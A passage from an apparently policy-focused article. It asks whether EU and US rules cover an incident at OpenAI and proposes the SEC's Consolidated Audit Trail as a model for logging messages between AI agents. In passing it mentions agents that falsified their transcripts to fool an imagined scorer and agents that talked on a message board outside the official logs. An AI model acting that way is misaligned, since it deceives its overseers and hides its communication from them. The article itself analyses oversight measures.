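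The rules partly cover purely internal use. A company that builds a high-risk system for its own use in the EU counts as its provider, so it has to keep logs. Article 73's reporting duty applies to systems "placed on the Union market", which arguably excludes those used only in-house, but the company would still have to report as a deployer under Article 26.

The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. A cybersecurity test like the one at OpenAI would therefore probably fall outside these four articles even after 2027. Article 55 may come closer to covering such a test. Since August 2025, it has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, but the research model that most of the agents ran on was not, so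 it is debatable how much of the incident the article covers.

### American laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. Large developers of frontier models must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, but the definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether agents that falsified their transcripts to fool an imagined scorer meet that test.

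State legislatures have also considered bills on AI auditing, including Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405. The version of AB 1405 that the California Assembly passed in 2025 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish a register of them and accept reports of misconduct from the public. The register would help companies choose an auditor, but it would not give auditors any right of access, so it would not have changed the terms at OpenAI.

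On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Tom's Guide points out that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what they publish. The accord may make refusing an audit more embarrassing, but a company that accepts one can still negotiate terms like those of August.

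### The Consolidated Audit Trail

A legal right to inspect one developer's logs is not enough when the agents belong to many firms. Securities regulators in the United States had the same problem with trading records. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, with the Dow Jones index at one point down almost 1,000 points. Exchanges and brokers each kept their own records, in different formats. Regulators needed nearly five months to publish their reconstruction of this "flash crash".

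That same month, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a single record of all orders, and it adopted the requirement, Rule 613, in 2012. Brokers began reporting to the resulting Consolidated Audit Trail in 2020, after the first contractor had failed to deliver a working system and lost the job.

The trail follows each order from the customer to the trade. Suppose a customer asks broker X to buy shares. X passes the order to broker Y, which sends it to an exchange.

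1. X records the order under its own number and links it to a code for the customer.
2. When X sends the order on, it attaches an identifier. X reports that it sent an order with this identifier, and Y reports that it received one.
3. Y and the exchange do the same for the next transfer.
4. Everyone submits these reports to a central database by 8 a.m. on the next trading day.
5. The database matches each sending with its receipt and joins the pieces into one history. If a piece has no match, the firms have to correct their reports.

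The investigators at OpenAI had to restore links of this kind by searching transcripts. Brokers and exchanges can number their internal records differently, as long as they agree on an identifier for each transfer and both report it. If one side fails to report a transfer, the other side's report shows that a record is missing.

Brokers must generally keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official US time, and exchanges within 100 microseconds. Two brokers' clocks can therefore differ by up to 100 milliseconds. If their reports show unrelated orders 60 milliseconds apart, a regulator cannot be sure which came first. Within the history of a single order, the regulator can use the links between steps to establish their sequence, regardless of the clocks.

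When the SEC approved the detailed plan for the audit trail in 2016, it estimated that the industry would spend about $2.4 billion to set it up and $1.7 billion a year after that. The central system alone came to cost more than $200 million a year, several times the original estimate. Brokers and exchanges have fought over who should pay, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's funding arrangement, partly because the agency had relied on an outdated cost analysis.

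Privacy caused a more basic dispute. Critics objected to a government database that can connect millions of investors with every trade they make, and feared that hackers would steal the data. Some sued on constitutional grounds. The SEC gave way in stages. In 2020 it allowed firms to leave out social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers, and in February 2025 it dropped the requirement to report the names and addresses of individual investors. Regulators can still follow one customer's orders through a code, and ask the broker for the name when they need it. Later in 2025, the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, ordered a comprehensive review of the audit trail.

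A similar system for agents could copy the transfer identifiers, the reports from both sides and the use of codes in place of names. Firms could hold the logs until there is an incident, which would avoid some of the cost and the privacy dispute, but the law would have to require firms to keep them.

The contents would be harder to standardise, because an order to buy shares has a price, a quantity and a few other fields, while R's message to B can be about anything. The trail also records only orders and trades. It omits a telephone call in which two traders arrange a price, just as a log of agents' official messages would omit their message board.

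The SEC could impose the audit trail mainly because it already had authority over every American exchange and broker. The operator of a shared platform for agents could likewise require both sides to report as a condition of entry. Reid and colleagues find no central authority on the open internet. Agents there may belong to firms in many countries, and no regulator could impose such a trail on all of them.
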